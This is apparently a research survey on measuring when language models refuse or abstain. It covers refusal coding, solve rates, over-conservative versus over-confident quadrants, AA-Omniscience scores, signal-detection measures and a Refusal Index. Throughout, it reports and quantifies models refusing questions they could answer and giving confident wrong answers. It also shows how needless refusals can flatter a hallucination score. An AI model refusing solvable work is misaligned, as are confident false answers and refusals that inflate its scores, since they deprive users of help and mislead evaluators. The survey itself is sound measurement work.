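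Researchers have to remove safety refusals before comparing refusals with solve rates, but a response like "I can't help with that" includes no reason. Von Recum and colleagues sort refusals into 16 categories and allow several to apply to one response. They count a response as a refusal when the share of annotators who label it one reaches a threshold, which researchers can adjust.

Whether partial refusals, such as "I can't do X but can do Y", count as refusals can change a study's results. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse sensitive requests. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2's predictions were 88.9% accurate and Llama 3.1 405B's were 80.0% accurate. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%.

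Explicit rules help a judge identify abstention. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents, which can block one risky step of a task and complete the rest. At first the judge did not count this as abstention, so its instructions had to cover the case. In a check of 200 responses, all three human annotators agreed on 91.5%.

### A case in which rules beat a judge

Khoeurn and colleagues compared a phrase rule and a judge model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with human verdicts on whether each answer to the ten unanswerable questions was a refusal. The rule matched 67 of the 80 verdicts, and the judge matched 45. Coin tosses would match about 40.

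The rule codes a response as a refusal if it is shorter than 400 characters and contains the Korean for "cannot be confirmed". One of the two systems in the comparison had instructions to reply with that phrase whenever the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. The rule was therefore close to a search for a required phrase, and it might do much worse on a model that refuses in its own words.

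The test was also smaller than it looks, because the 80 verdicts cover only 20 answers, one from each system to each of the ten questions. The rule coded all ten answers from one system as refusals and none of the ten from the other. Coding the answers by system alone, without reading them, would therefore have matched the same 67 verdicts.

The human verdicts also had problems. Eight of the rule's 13 disagreements were with one reviewer. One reviewer also misread the refusal item as asking whether a refusal would be appropriate, and had to rate the ten questions again. The judge may have made a similar mistake, since its field for refusals was named "abstention_correct". Nobody checked whether hedges were correctly distinguished from answers, although most of one system's responses to these questions were hedges. The study is good evidence that this judge was unreliable with these instructions,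 but weak evidence that rules are generally better than judges.

### The refusal probability of a question

One response does not settle whether a model refuses a question, even if that response is coded correctly. The model's refusal probability, r, is the chance that it refuses the question under fixed settings when it has the option. If m of n responses are refusals, the estimate of r is m/n. Pan and colleagues drew 100 responses per question at temperature 1 to check a method that takes less compute against this estimate. The standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 responses, but can reach about 18 with eight.

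A model that refuses a question will often, but not always, refuse it again. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions. When a model chose "Unknown", they asked it the same question three more times. It chose "Unknown" all three times in 66.1% of cases and gave a definite answer at least once in the rest.

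Gondil reports a sharper pattern for safety refusals, in which each model refused at most one request between 40% and 60% of the time. However, each request had only three wordings. With one response to each, a request's refusal rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the scarcity of rates near 50% comes largely from the design. GPT-5.2 responded inconsistently to 75 of the 300 requests.

Researchers can classify each question by the majority of its responses, or record the fraction of its responses that are refusals. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 solvable questions with probability 0.4. Adding up the fractions gives 40 refusals on average. If researchers draw eight responses per question and code a question as refused when at least five are refusals, they will record about 17. With hundreds of responses per question, the majority count would fall almost to zero. At a refusal probability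 of 0.6, the majority count would be about 59 with eight responses and would approach 100 with hundreds.

Fractional counts are the better default because they do not depend on the sample size in this way and they match what people experience when they ask a question once. Majority coding makes sense if the product draws several responses and refuses when most of them are refusals. A solve rate, however, needs some threshold to decide whether a refusal was warranted.

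### When refusals count as failures

The main danger is the circularity described earlier, in which a model's refusals lower its own measured solve rate. Let p be the model's chance of success when it has to answer. If its refusals are unrelated to whether a particular attempt would have succeeded, the share of correct responses is

observed success rate = (1 − r) · p

A model that would answer a question correctly 90% of the time but refuses 60% of the time scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. With a threshold of 50%, the question is labelled unsolvable and every refusal looks justified. At 90% accuracy, this happens whenever the model refuses more than 44% of the time.

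The mistake affects the answers too. If the model were asked 100 such questions once each, it would refuse about 60 and answer about 40, 36 of them correctly. The refusals should all count as over-conservative, but with the faulty labels none of them do, and all 40 answers count as over-confident, including the 36 correct ones.

If the same responses are used for majority coding of both labels, no question can be both "solvable" and "refused", so over-conservatism would be zero for any model. Guan and colleagues find some over-conservatism, so they did not use this exact combination. But they do not specify whether the model could refuse while they measured its solve rates, so a milder form of this problem may remain.

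In Ling and colleagues' experiment, adding "Unknown" as an option to the true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average. On one set of logic problems, GPT-5.4-nano fell from 61.9% to 23.2% because it chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of them. The meaning of the extra option hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean", a word that no list of refusal phrases would include, one model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four answers had little effect.

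When Ling and colleagues removed the option to decline and repeated the declined questions, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%. If the models knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew about a third, since 0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66. So the refusals hid many answers that the models could give, but the models could probably only guess on most of the declined questions.

Asking a model why it refused would not have uncovered this. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the stated reason was that nobody could answer the question, although every question had a definite answer. Ling and colleagues also used a small language model to extract a conclusion from the reasoning before each refusal. The conclusion was correct in 40.6% of cases, which they take as a sign that the models had the answer and suppressed it. But it was wrong in 37.4%, so this is weak evidence when the only choices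 are true and false. Making the model answer is a more direct test.

### Asking again without the option to refuse

Pan and colleagues do this in two passes over a set of questions. In the first, the model may answer or write UNANSWERED. The prompt contains ten worked examples, and the researchers vary its wording and how many of the examples end in a refusal. In the most cautious version, six of the ten end in a refusal.

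In the second pass, the researchers ask the model only the questions it refused. They instruct it to always give an answer and never write UNANSWERED, and all the examples in the prompt now contain answers. If the model still refuses, they count the response as wrong.

They then combine the results, using the first response to a question if it was an answer and the forced answer if it was a refusal. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions, and the two passes give these counts:

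| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 45 | 15 |
| Refused, then made to answer | 10 | 30 |

The second pass raises the number of questions the model appears able to answer from 45 to 55, because the model correctly answers a quarter of the questions it had refused. Pan and colleagues use the four counts to calculate the Refusal Index, their measure of discrimination.

The method also corrects the score in the earlier example. A model with a solve rate of 0.9 and a refusal probability of 0.6 answers correctly in the first pass 36% of the time. Another 54% of the time, it refuses in the first pass and answers correctly in the second. The total is 90%, its true solve rate.

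This correction works for averages over many questions, but one forced answer is weak evidence about any single question. The ten correct forced answers in the table might come from ten questions that the model always gets right, or from 40 that it gets right a quarter of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, ten refusals would be over-conservative in the first case and none in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires forcing an answer to each question several times.

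A forced answer also starts from scratch instead of continuing the attempt that ended in refusal. If a model searches unsuccessfully for a solution to a Countdown puzzle and refuses, the second pass may take a better approach from the start. A correct answer would then show that the model can solve the puzzle, but not that its first attempt was worth continuing.

The change of prompt may itself affect performance. Pan and colleagues found that, among questions answered under both prompts, more than 90% received the same grade, right or wrong. This check leaves out the refused questions, where the change matters most. Agreement will also be high whenever a model is nearly always wrong. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, got about 6% of the questions it attempted right on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Two unrelated sets of grades with that accuracy would agree 89% of the time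 by chance.

Some models may continue to refuse. Pan and colleagues report that most rarely do so with their second prompt, but counting the remaining refusals as failures can still hide some correct answers, so it is safer to give a range. If four of the 40 forced responses in the table were refusals, the number of hidden correct answers would be between 10 and 14. Safety refusals would be a much larger problem, because a model that declines a dangerous request will probably decline it again, and its refusal would then look like a lack of ability. Pan and colleagues limit their method to factual questions and caution against applying it to safety refusals.

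A model can also respond to the second prompt, which asks for a brief answer after some reasoning, by guessing instead of trying to solve the problem. The models in *ReasoningWeekly* did something similar when they returned answers they had identified as wrong. The forced result would then understate what the model can solve. Researchers could look for guessing by comparing the length of the reasoning in the two passes, or by checking whether the forced answers to a puzzle follow its rules. On true-or-false questions, however, guessing makes a model look more capable than it is.

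Researchers can reduce several of these problems by forcing the model to answer every question several times with one fixed prompt, including questions it was willing to answer. They can estimate the refusal probability from a separate set of responses in which the model may refuse. For 300 puzzles and nine responses of each kind, this takes 5,400 responses, while the two-pass method needs at most 600.

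## The four outcomes and the rates computed from them

Once researchers have labelled a question solvable or unsolvable, and coded the response as an answer or a refusal, there are four possible outcomes. Guan and colleagues call them "capability quadrants":

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable question | A: ideal answer | B: over-conservative |
| Unsolvable question | C: over-confident | D: ideal refusal |

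They compute two rates from the counts in these cells:

refusal recall = D / (C + D)

capability loss = B / (A + B)

Refusal recall is the share of unsolvable questions that the model refuses, so higher is better. Capability loss is the share of solvable questions that it refuses, so lower is better. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and can solve 60 of them:

| | Answers | Refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
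| Solvable | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Unsolvable | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The model in the example has a refusal recall of 16/40, or 40%, and a capability loss of 9/60, or 15%. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything has 100% on both and a model that never refuses has 0% on both. If the model in the example had picked its 25 refusals at random, both rates would be about 25%, so the gap between 40% and 15% suggests that its refusals are somewhat related to what it can solve.

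In the same table, 24% of all questions get over-confident answers and 9% get over-conservative refusals. Guan and colleagues compared shares of this kind when they found that over-confidence is about six times as common as over-conservatism. These shares depend on how many unsolvable questions the test contains. Someone who has just received a refusal might care more about the share of refusals that were warranted, D / (B + D), which is 16/25, or 64%, here.

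If researchers estimate the refusal probability for each question as the fraction of responses that are refusals, refusal recall is the average refusal probability over the unsolvable questions, and capability loss is the average over the solvable ones.

Cells A and C record the decision to answer, whatever the answer turns out to be. If a model answers a question with a solve rate of 0.7 ten times, about three of the answers will be wrong, but all ten belong in A. The 100 questions might break down like this:

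| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 46 | 5 | 9 |
| Unsolvable | 4 | 20 | 16 |

Five of the "ideal" answers are wrong, and four of the "over-confident" ones are right. The labels are a sensible way to judge decisions, because a good decision to answer can still produce a wrong answer. But they don't measure how often the model gives a user a false answer, which here is 25 times in 100. Reporting all six cells would show both the quality of the decisions and the rate of false answers.

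### Two earlier schemes

Cheng and colleagues also sort responses into four groups, but with a different rule for answers. A right answer is a "known known" and a wrong answer is an "unknown unknown", whatever the question's label. Only refusals depend on the label. Refusing a question labelled unknown is a "known unknown", and refusing one labelled known is an "unknown known". Their main score adds the two good groups:

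truthful rate = (right answers + refusals of questions labelled unknown) / all questions

In the example above, this is (50 + 16)/100, or 66%. The share of good decisions, (A + D)/100, is 67%. The two rates are close because five unlucky answers and four lucky ones nearly cancel out.

Lucky answers mattered more in Cheng and colleagues' own results. After they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to decline questions it did not know, its responses on their TriviaQA test were 28.57% right answers, 6.00% wrong answers, 46.19% refusals of "unknown" questions and 19.24% refusals of "known" ones. Since 54.95% of the questions were labeled unknown, the model must have answered "unknown" questions amounting to 8.76% of the test. Only 6.00% of all responses were wrong answers, so at least 2.76 of those 8.76 points were right answers, which Cheng and colleagues' scheme counts as knowledge. With the same labels,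 Guan and colleagues' scheme would count all 8.76 points as over-confidence. The strict ten-out-of-ten rule probably explains many of the right answers to "unknown" questions.

The same figures give a refusal recall of 46.19/54.95, or 84%, and a capability loss of 19.24/45.05, or 43%. The truthful rate of 74.75% gives little indication that the model refused more than two in five of the questions it had previously answered correctly ten times out of ten.

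A model needs no knowledge to get a high truthful rate. If it refused every question, its rate would equal the share of questions labelled unknown, which was 75.35% on Natural Questions. The best of the six methods that Cheng and colleagues tested reached 72.30% on that dataset.

Yang and colleagues compare a model's responses before and after training, using one answer to each question at temperature 0 each time. Suppose a model originally gave 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and never refused:

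| After training | Right before | Wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 4 |
| Wrong | 3 | 16 |
| Refused | 9 | 20 |

Their *over-conservativeness score* is the share of previously right answers that have become refusals, here 9/60 or 15%. Their *prudence score* covers the questions that the model did not get right before and still does not get right. It is the share of these that the model now refuses, here 20/36 or 56%. (If the original model had refused some questions, those would count alongside the ones it got wrong.) The two scores combine into a third:

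honesty score = ½ · (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

The result is 70% in this example. A model that always refuses scores 50%, as does one that never refuses, so the honesty score is harder to inflate than the truthful rate. When Yang and colleagues only told Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model that it could decline, its prudence score was 33.77% and its over-conservativeness score was 12.50%, giving an honesty score of 60.64%.

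The prudence score leaves out the four questions that the model learned to answer. The three that went from right to wrong stay in the denominator of the over-conservativeness score but carry no penalty, because Yang and colleagues regard them as forgetting rather than dishonesty. But a model may also refuse a question because training has destroyed its ability to answer it. It should refuse in that case, yet the scheme would count the refusal as over-conservative. Cheng and colleagues' labels have the same weakness, since they come from the model before fine-tuning. Researchers can avoid this problem by sampling forced answers from the trained model.

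If a model writes that it cannot answer but includes the correct answer anyway, Yang and colleagues count the response as a refusal in these scores and as correct when they compute accuracy.

The next table applies the three schemes to the same responses, assuming that Guan and colleagues' label matches the true solve rate and that Cheng and colleagues' ten samples include at least one wrong answer.

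| Solve rate and response | Guan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, right answer | Ideal answer | Known known | No error |
| 0.7, wrong answer | Ideal answer | Unknown unknown | Forgetting if right before, imprudent if wrong before |
| 0.7, refusal | Over-conservative | Known unknown | Over-conservative if right before, prudent if wrong before |
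| 0.2, right answer | Over-confident | Known known | No error |
| 0.2, wrong answer | Over-confident | Unknown unknown | Forgetting if right before, imprudent if wrong before |
| 0.2, refusal | Ideal refusal | Known unknown | Over-conservative if right before, prudent if wrong before |

The schemes agree most on questions that a model nearly always or nearly never gets right. On the rest, the same refusal can count as an error in one paper and a success in another. Guan and colleagues' scheme is the most consistent of the three for measuring whether a model refuses the right questions, because it scores answers and refusals against the same sampled label.

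### Scores that need no solve rate

Many evaluations skip the sampling and count only correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Guan and colleagues do this themselves when they test their trained models. Writing N for the number of responses, with subscripts for correct, wrong and refused, their two main scores are:

reliability score = (N_correct + 0.5 · N_refused) / N

futile rate = N_wrong / (N_wrong + N_refused)

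The futile rate is the share of failures in which the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses very similar scores. A grading model marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). A partially correct answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the scores as follows:

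net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Their paper calls the first one the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

If there are no partial answers, the hallucination rate equals the futile rate. The net score is then 100 · (2 · reliability − 1), so it ranks models in the same order as the reliability score. A model with 60 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 refusals has a reliability score of 0.75 and a net score of 50, and its futile rate and hallucination rate are both 25%.

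Suppose two models both have these counts, but model X could have solved all 30 questions it refused and model Y could have solved none of its 30. For simplicity, assume that both can solve the 60 questions they got right and cannot solve the 10 they got wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 50 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 25% | 25% |
| Refusal recall | 0% | 75% |
| Capability loss | 33% | 0% |
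| Net score if it never refused | 80 | 20 |

Model X refuses only questions it can solve. Model Y refuses three quarters of the questions it can't solve and answers all the others. Any score computed from the three counts is the same for both models, even though X would gain 30 points by never refusing and Y would lose 30.

Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as how often a model answers incorrectly "when it should have refused". This description fits Y, which should have refused 40 questions and answered 10 of them. X should have refused only 10 questions and answered them all, so by the same description its rate should be 100%. The formula gives 25% because it counts every refused question as one the model could not have answered.

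Needless refusals can therefore make the hallucination rate look better. If either model also refused 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, its hallucination rate would fall from 25% to 10/60, or 17%. Its net score would worsen, from 50 to 30, but it would drop by the same amount if the model could no longer answer those 20 questions and was right to refuse.

### AA-Omniscience in practice

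The first version of the test had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools or reference material. The prompt tells them to say clearly when they do not know the answer, because that is better than answering incorrectly. It sets no confidence threshold for answering, but with the net score's points of +1, 0 and −1, the break-even chance of success is again 0.5.

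Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, only three had a net score above 0, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. As they acknowledge, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0, while refusing everything would still score 0. The change would also lower the chance of success at which answering breaks even with refusing, from one half to one third.

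The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones, so scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version. These were the leading results in early December 2026, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026):

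| Measure | Leading results |
|---|---|
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2: 67 at its "max" setting, 65 at "xhigh", 64 at "high" |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2: 79%, 78% and 77% at the same settings |
| Hallucination rate (lowest is best) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) 4%, Gemini 4 Argon (high) 4%, LFM3-1.7B 8% |

Refusing everything would no longer put a model near the top, since the leaders' net scores are now far above 0.

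Google's models seem to have become much more likely to decline to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 on the first version and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, so Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, which puts its hallucination rate above 80%. The new questions may explain part of the fall to 4%, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

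Claude Fable 5.2 leads on net score in a different way, by answering so many questions correctly. At the "max" setting, its accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that about 12% of its answers were wrong and the other 9% were partially correct or not attempted. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, which means it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

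The Fable results are also labeled "default fallback". Fallback is an Anthropic mechanism that can pass messages flagged as a safety risk to another Claude model, so some of the answers may come from a different model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. Comparing Fable's refusals with its solve rates would require the same fallback setting in both measurements.

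### How much over-conservatism the scores could hide

The published figures set limits on capability loss even without forced answers. At most 9% of Claude Fable 5.2's responses were refusals. Its capability loss would be about 9/(79 + 9), or 10%, if it could have answered all of these questions correctly, and 0% if it could have answered none of them. This estimate is rough because it treats a single answer as proof of whether the model can solve a question.

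The possible range of capability loss is much wider for a model that rarely hallucinates. With an accuracy of 50%, a hallucination rate of 4% and no partial answers, a model would give 2 wrong answers and 48 refusals per hundred questions. Its capability loss could be anywhere from 0% to 49% (48/98). Over-conservatism can therefore be hardest to judge from the scores of the models with the lowest hallucination rates. A small model such as LFM3-1.7B might have a low rate because it can answer few of the questions and refuses the rest, or because it also refuses many questions it could answer.

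Accuracy is incomplete for the same reason. Jackson and colleagues use it to compare models' knowledge, but a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. In their results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which implies about 22% wrong answers and 62% that were partial or not attempted. GPT-5 at its "high" setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which leaves about 12% partial or not attempted. GPT-5 probably had more knowledge, but some of the 23-point gap in accuracy may be due to Haiku declining questions it could have answered correctly.

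Refusals can also contain partial knowledge. The instructions for the grading model include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The example response is that the model does not know the answer, but it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the instructions grade the response as not attempted. That is reasonable because the model has not chosen either name, but if it had to choose, it might well be right.

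A September 2026 comparison shows how the problem affects real results. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the first version of the test, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. That is 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0 for Fable 5. The newer model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so their net scores were level.

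There are at least two explanations. Fable 5.1 might be able to solve more questions than Fable 5 and also guess more often on those it can't solve. Or the two models might be able to solve the same number, with Fable 5.1 attempting about four more questions in every hundred and getting half of them right. In that case, its higher accuracy would come entirely from attempting more questions. Forcing both models to answer every question would help separate the explanations, because any remaining difference in accuracy couldn't come from how often they answer.

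Including the hallucination rate in a larger score can also discourage correct answers. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines several tests, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals, roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5.2, would get 7.9 points from the first component and 2.14 from the second, or 10.04 in total. If it replaced one refusal with a correct answer, accuracy would contribute 8.0 points, but the hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, reducing the second component to 2.0 points. The total would fall slightly to 10.00, even though the model would be more useful and just as truthful.

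The hallucination rate can rise when a model correctly answers a question instead of refusing it, because the question leaves the denominator while the number of wrong answers stays the same. Refusal recall does not have this flaw because its denominator is the number of questions the model cannot solve, which doesn't change when the model answers a solvable question instead of refusing it.

One ordinary run per question doesn't provide enough information to compute refusal recall. Jackson and colleagues justify the single run by showing that the overall score barely changed when they repeated the test ten times with a sample of models. A stable overall score is enough to rank models, but it doesn't give the solve rate for any individual question. Artificial Analysis' published method also doesn't include a second pass in which models have to answer the questions they refused.

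Such a pass would cover few questions for some models. Claude Fable 5.2 refused at most about 270 of the 3,000 questions. A model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% would have to answer up to 1,440.

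## Comparing over-confidence with over-conservatism fairly

The simplest comparison divides the number of over-confident answers (C) by the number of over-conservative refusals (B), as in the sixfold difference that Guan and colleagues report. This ratio depends heavily on how many of the questions the model can solve.

Suppose a model has a refusal recall of 60% and a capability loss of 5%. It therefore answers 40% of the questions it cannot solve and refuses 5% of those it can. These would be its errors on tests of 100 questions:

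| Solvable questions | Over-confident answers (C) | Over-conservative refusals (B) | C/B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| 70% | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 2 | 4.75 | 0.42 |

If s is the share of questions that are solvable, the ratio is

C/B = (1 − s)/s × (1 − refusal recall)/capability loss

The second factor is 0.40/0.05 = 8 in every row. Only the first factor, the question mix, changes.

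Solvability labels are specific to each model, so two models have different mixes of solvable and unsolvable questions even on the same test. If a model went from solving 30% of a test to solving 95% and kept the same two rates, C/B would fall from 18.7 to 0.42. The model would appear to have switched from over-confidence to over-conservatism, although only its ability to solve the questions had changed.

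Dividing the two error rates instead of the counts gives 8 whatever the mix of solvable and unsolvable questions. But a model that refuses one question in nine at random also gets 8, since it answers 8/9 of the unsolvable questions and refuses 1/9 of the solvable ones. A single ratio therefore can't distinguish a model that seldom refuses, but does so more often on questions it can't solve, from one that refuses at random.

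### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of stimuli apart, gives discrimination and bias a number each. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas. To apply them to refusals, treat refusing an unsolvable question as a "hit" and refusing a solvable one as a "false alarm". The hit rate H is then the refusal recall, and the false-alarm rate F is the capability loss. The two measures are

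d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half the area under the curve lies below the mean, and z(0.05) is −1.64 because 5% of the area lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. For the model above, z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 1.90 and c is 0.70. Neither formula contains the share of solvable questions, so both values are the same in all three rows of the table.

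The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that it will fail, and that the model refuses when this evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows one normal distribution for solvable questions and another, with the same spread, for unsolvable ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is 0, the model's refusals are unrelated to what it can solve. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the means, so the model leans towards answering when c is positive and towards refusing when it is negative. If the example model lowered its threshold to the midpoint, it would refuse 83% of unsolvable questions and 17% of solvable ones, with d′ still at 1.90.

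A simpler measure is the difference H − F, here 0.55. It also doesn't depend on the mix, but it would rise to 0.66 if the model moved its threshold to the midpoint, so it reflects bias as well as discrimination. Swets, a psychologist, argued that every such index implies some model of the decision, even if it seems free of assumptions.

Researchers have used d′ and c on related problems. *AgentAbstain* has 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 told the two apart about equally well (d′ of 1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leaned towards acting (c of 0.47), while Opus 4.7 hardly leaned either way (0.01). Models can differ in this way and still have nearly the same overall accuracy. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of when to call a tool.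 Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

If d′ and c measure separate things, an instruction to be more cautious should change c and leave d′ roughly unchanged. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the instructions to 13 models and recorded which safe and unsafe requests they refused. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 with prompts that prioritized answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. Average d′ stayed between about 2.25 and 2.46 across the kinds of prompt. This is only indirect evidence about refusals on hard questions, because the study measured safety refusals. It also tested three of the models on no more than 30 requests each.

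The separation is less clean in *AgentAbstain*, which added a strict instruction to check each request and decline if anything was missing or contradictory. For Gemini 3 Flash, c fell from 0.85 to 0.24, but d′ also rose, from 1.49 to 1.90. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing which defects the tasks contained, which may explain the gain in d′. Gemini handled both versions correctly in 62.9% of pairs, up from 40.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 had started with no bias. The same instruction moved its c to −0.65 and barely changed its d′, and its score on pairs fell from 59.1% to 51.2%.

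### Where d′ and c can mislead

The two measures depend on which solvable questions are included, though not on the share of questions that are solvable. Suppose researchers double the number of solvable questions by adding very easy ones that the model never refuses. For the same model, capability loss then falls from 5% to 2.5%, d′ rises from 1.90 to 2.21, and c rises from 0.70 to 0.85.

Dong and colleagues argue that researchers should not compare c across benchmarks whose labels are only "yes" or "no", because the midpoint from which c is measured depends on the particular examples. For tool use, they instead propose a graded scale of evidence with a fixed zero. They find the score at which a model is as likely to act as not, and how steeply its behaviour changes with the score.

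Solve rates offer a similar scale for refusals. Researchers could plot each question's refusal probability against its solve rate and find where the curve crosses one half. If a model answered and refused equally often at a solve rate of 0.1, it would usually be over-confident on questions with solve rates between 0.1 and 0.5. The crossing point would have the same meaning on every test. The method fails for models that rarely refuse, because their curve never reaches one half. Dong and colleagues had this problem with 9 of the 21 models in their main comparison and had to extrapolate.

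The assumption of equal spread may also be wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three small models on factual questions and used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the evidence. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. In the two models trained to follow instructions, the spread for wrong answers was about 0.5 to 0.65 times the spread for correct ones.

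If refusals had the same pattern, with a ratio of 0.6, d′ would depend on the threshold. The example model has a d′ of 1.90 at a capability loss of 5%. If it refused more readily, until capability loss reached 20%, its refusal recall would rise to 94% and d′ to 2.43. An alternative measure allows for the unequal spread:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + b²)) · [z(H) − b · z(F)]

Here b is the spread for solvable questions divided by the spread for unsolvable ones, or 1/0.6. The result is 2.18 at both thresholds. (Cacioli's paper multiplies z(H) by the ratio instead of z(F), which would make the result vary with the threshold.) To estimate b, researchers need several pairs of H and F from the same model, for example from prompts that call for different amounts of caution. With only one pair, they cannot check the assumption.

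A rate of exactly 0 or 1 causes a different problem, because z is then infinite. Gupta and Tanwisuth use the common log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of questions. If a model refuses 16 of 40 unsolvable questions and none of 60 solvable ones, H becomes 16.5/41, F becomes 0.5/61, and d′ is 2.15. With ten times as many questions and the same refusal rates, d′ would be 2.89. The corrected value therefore depends on the number of questions and is best read as a rough lower limit.

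For a model that never refuses, the correction gives a meaningless d′. With 40 unsolvable and 60 solvable questions, d′ would be 0.15 only because the groups differ in size. Many models never refuse a puzzle unless told that they may, so researchers have to induce some refusals before they can measure how well these models distinguish solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones.

### The Refusal Index

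In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan and colleagues avoid labelling individual questions by using a Refusal Index, which is Spearman's rank correlation between refusal probability and error probability. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to fail, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

Pan and colleagues use the counts from their two passes instead of sampling many responses per question. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the refusal rate is 40% and the error rate, including forced answers, is 45%. If refusals and errors were unrelated, about 18 questions (0.40 × 0.45 × 100) would fall into both groups, but 30 do.

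To turn this excess into a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for refusal and one for error. The model refuses the 40% of questions with the highest refusal scores and fails the 45% with the highest error scores. A Gaussian copula links the two. A copula describes how two quantities vary together without restricting how each varies alone, and the Gaussian kind borrows the link from a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. The estimate is the ρ that best reproduces the four counts, here 0.703. A standard formula converts it into a rank correlation:

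Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2)

The result for this example is 0.69.

Pan and colleagues tested the index on 16 models and five datasets: the factual questions of SimpleQA, a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and three sets with misleading, contradictory or missing context. For five models on SimpleQA, they report how much each score varied across four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. They also measured how consistently each score ranked the models across eight settings, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They then repeated the consistency test after removing the variation in scores explained by accuracy, the refusal rate or both.

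| Score | Variation across prompts | W | W without accuracy | W without refusal rate | W without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Correct share of attempts | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| F-score | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Weighted score | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Refusal Index | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

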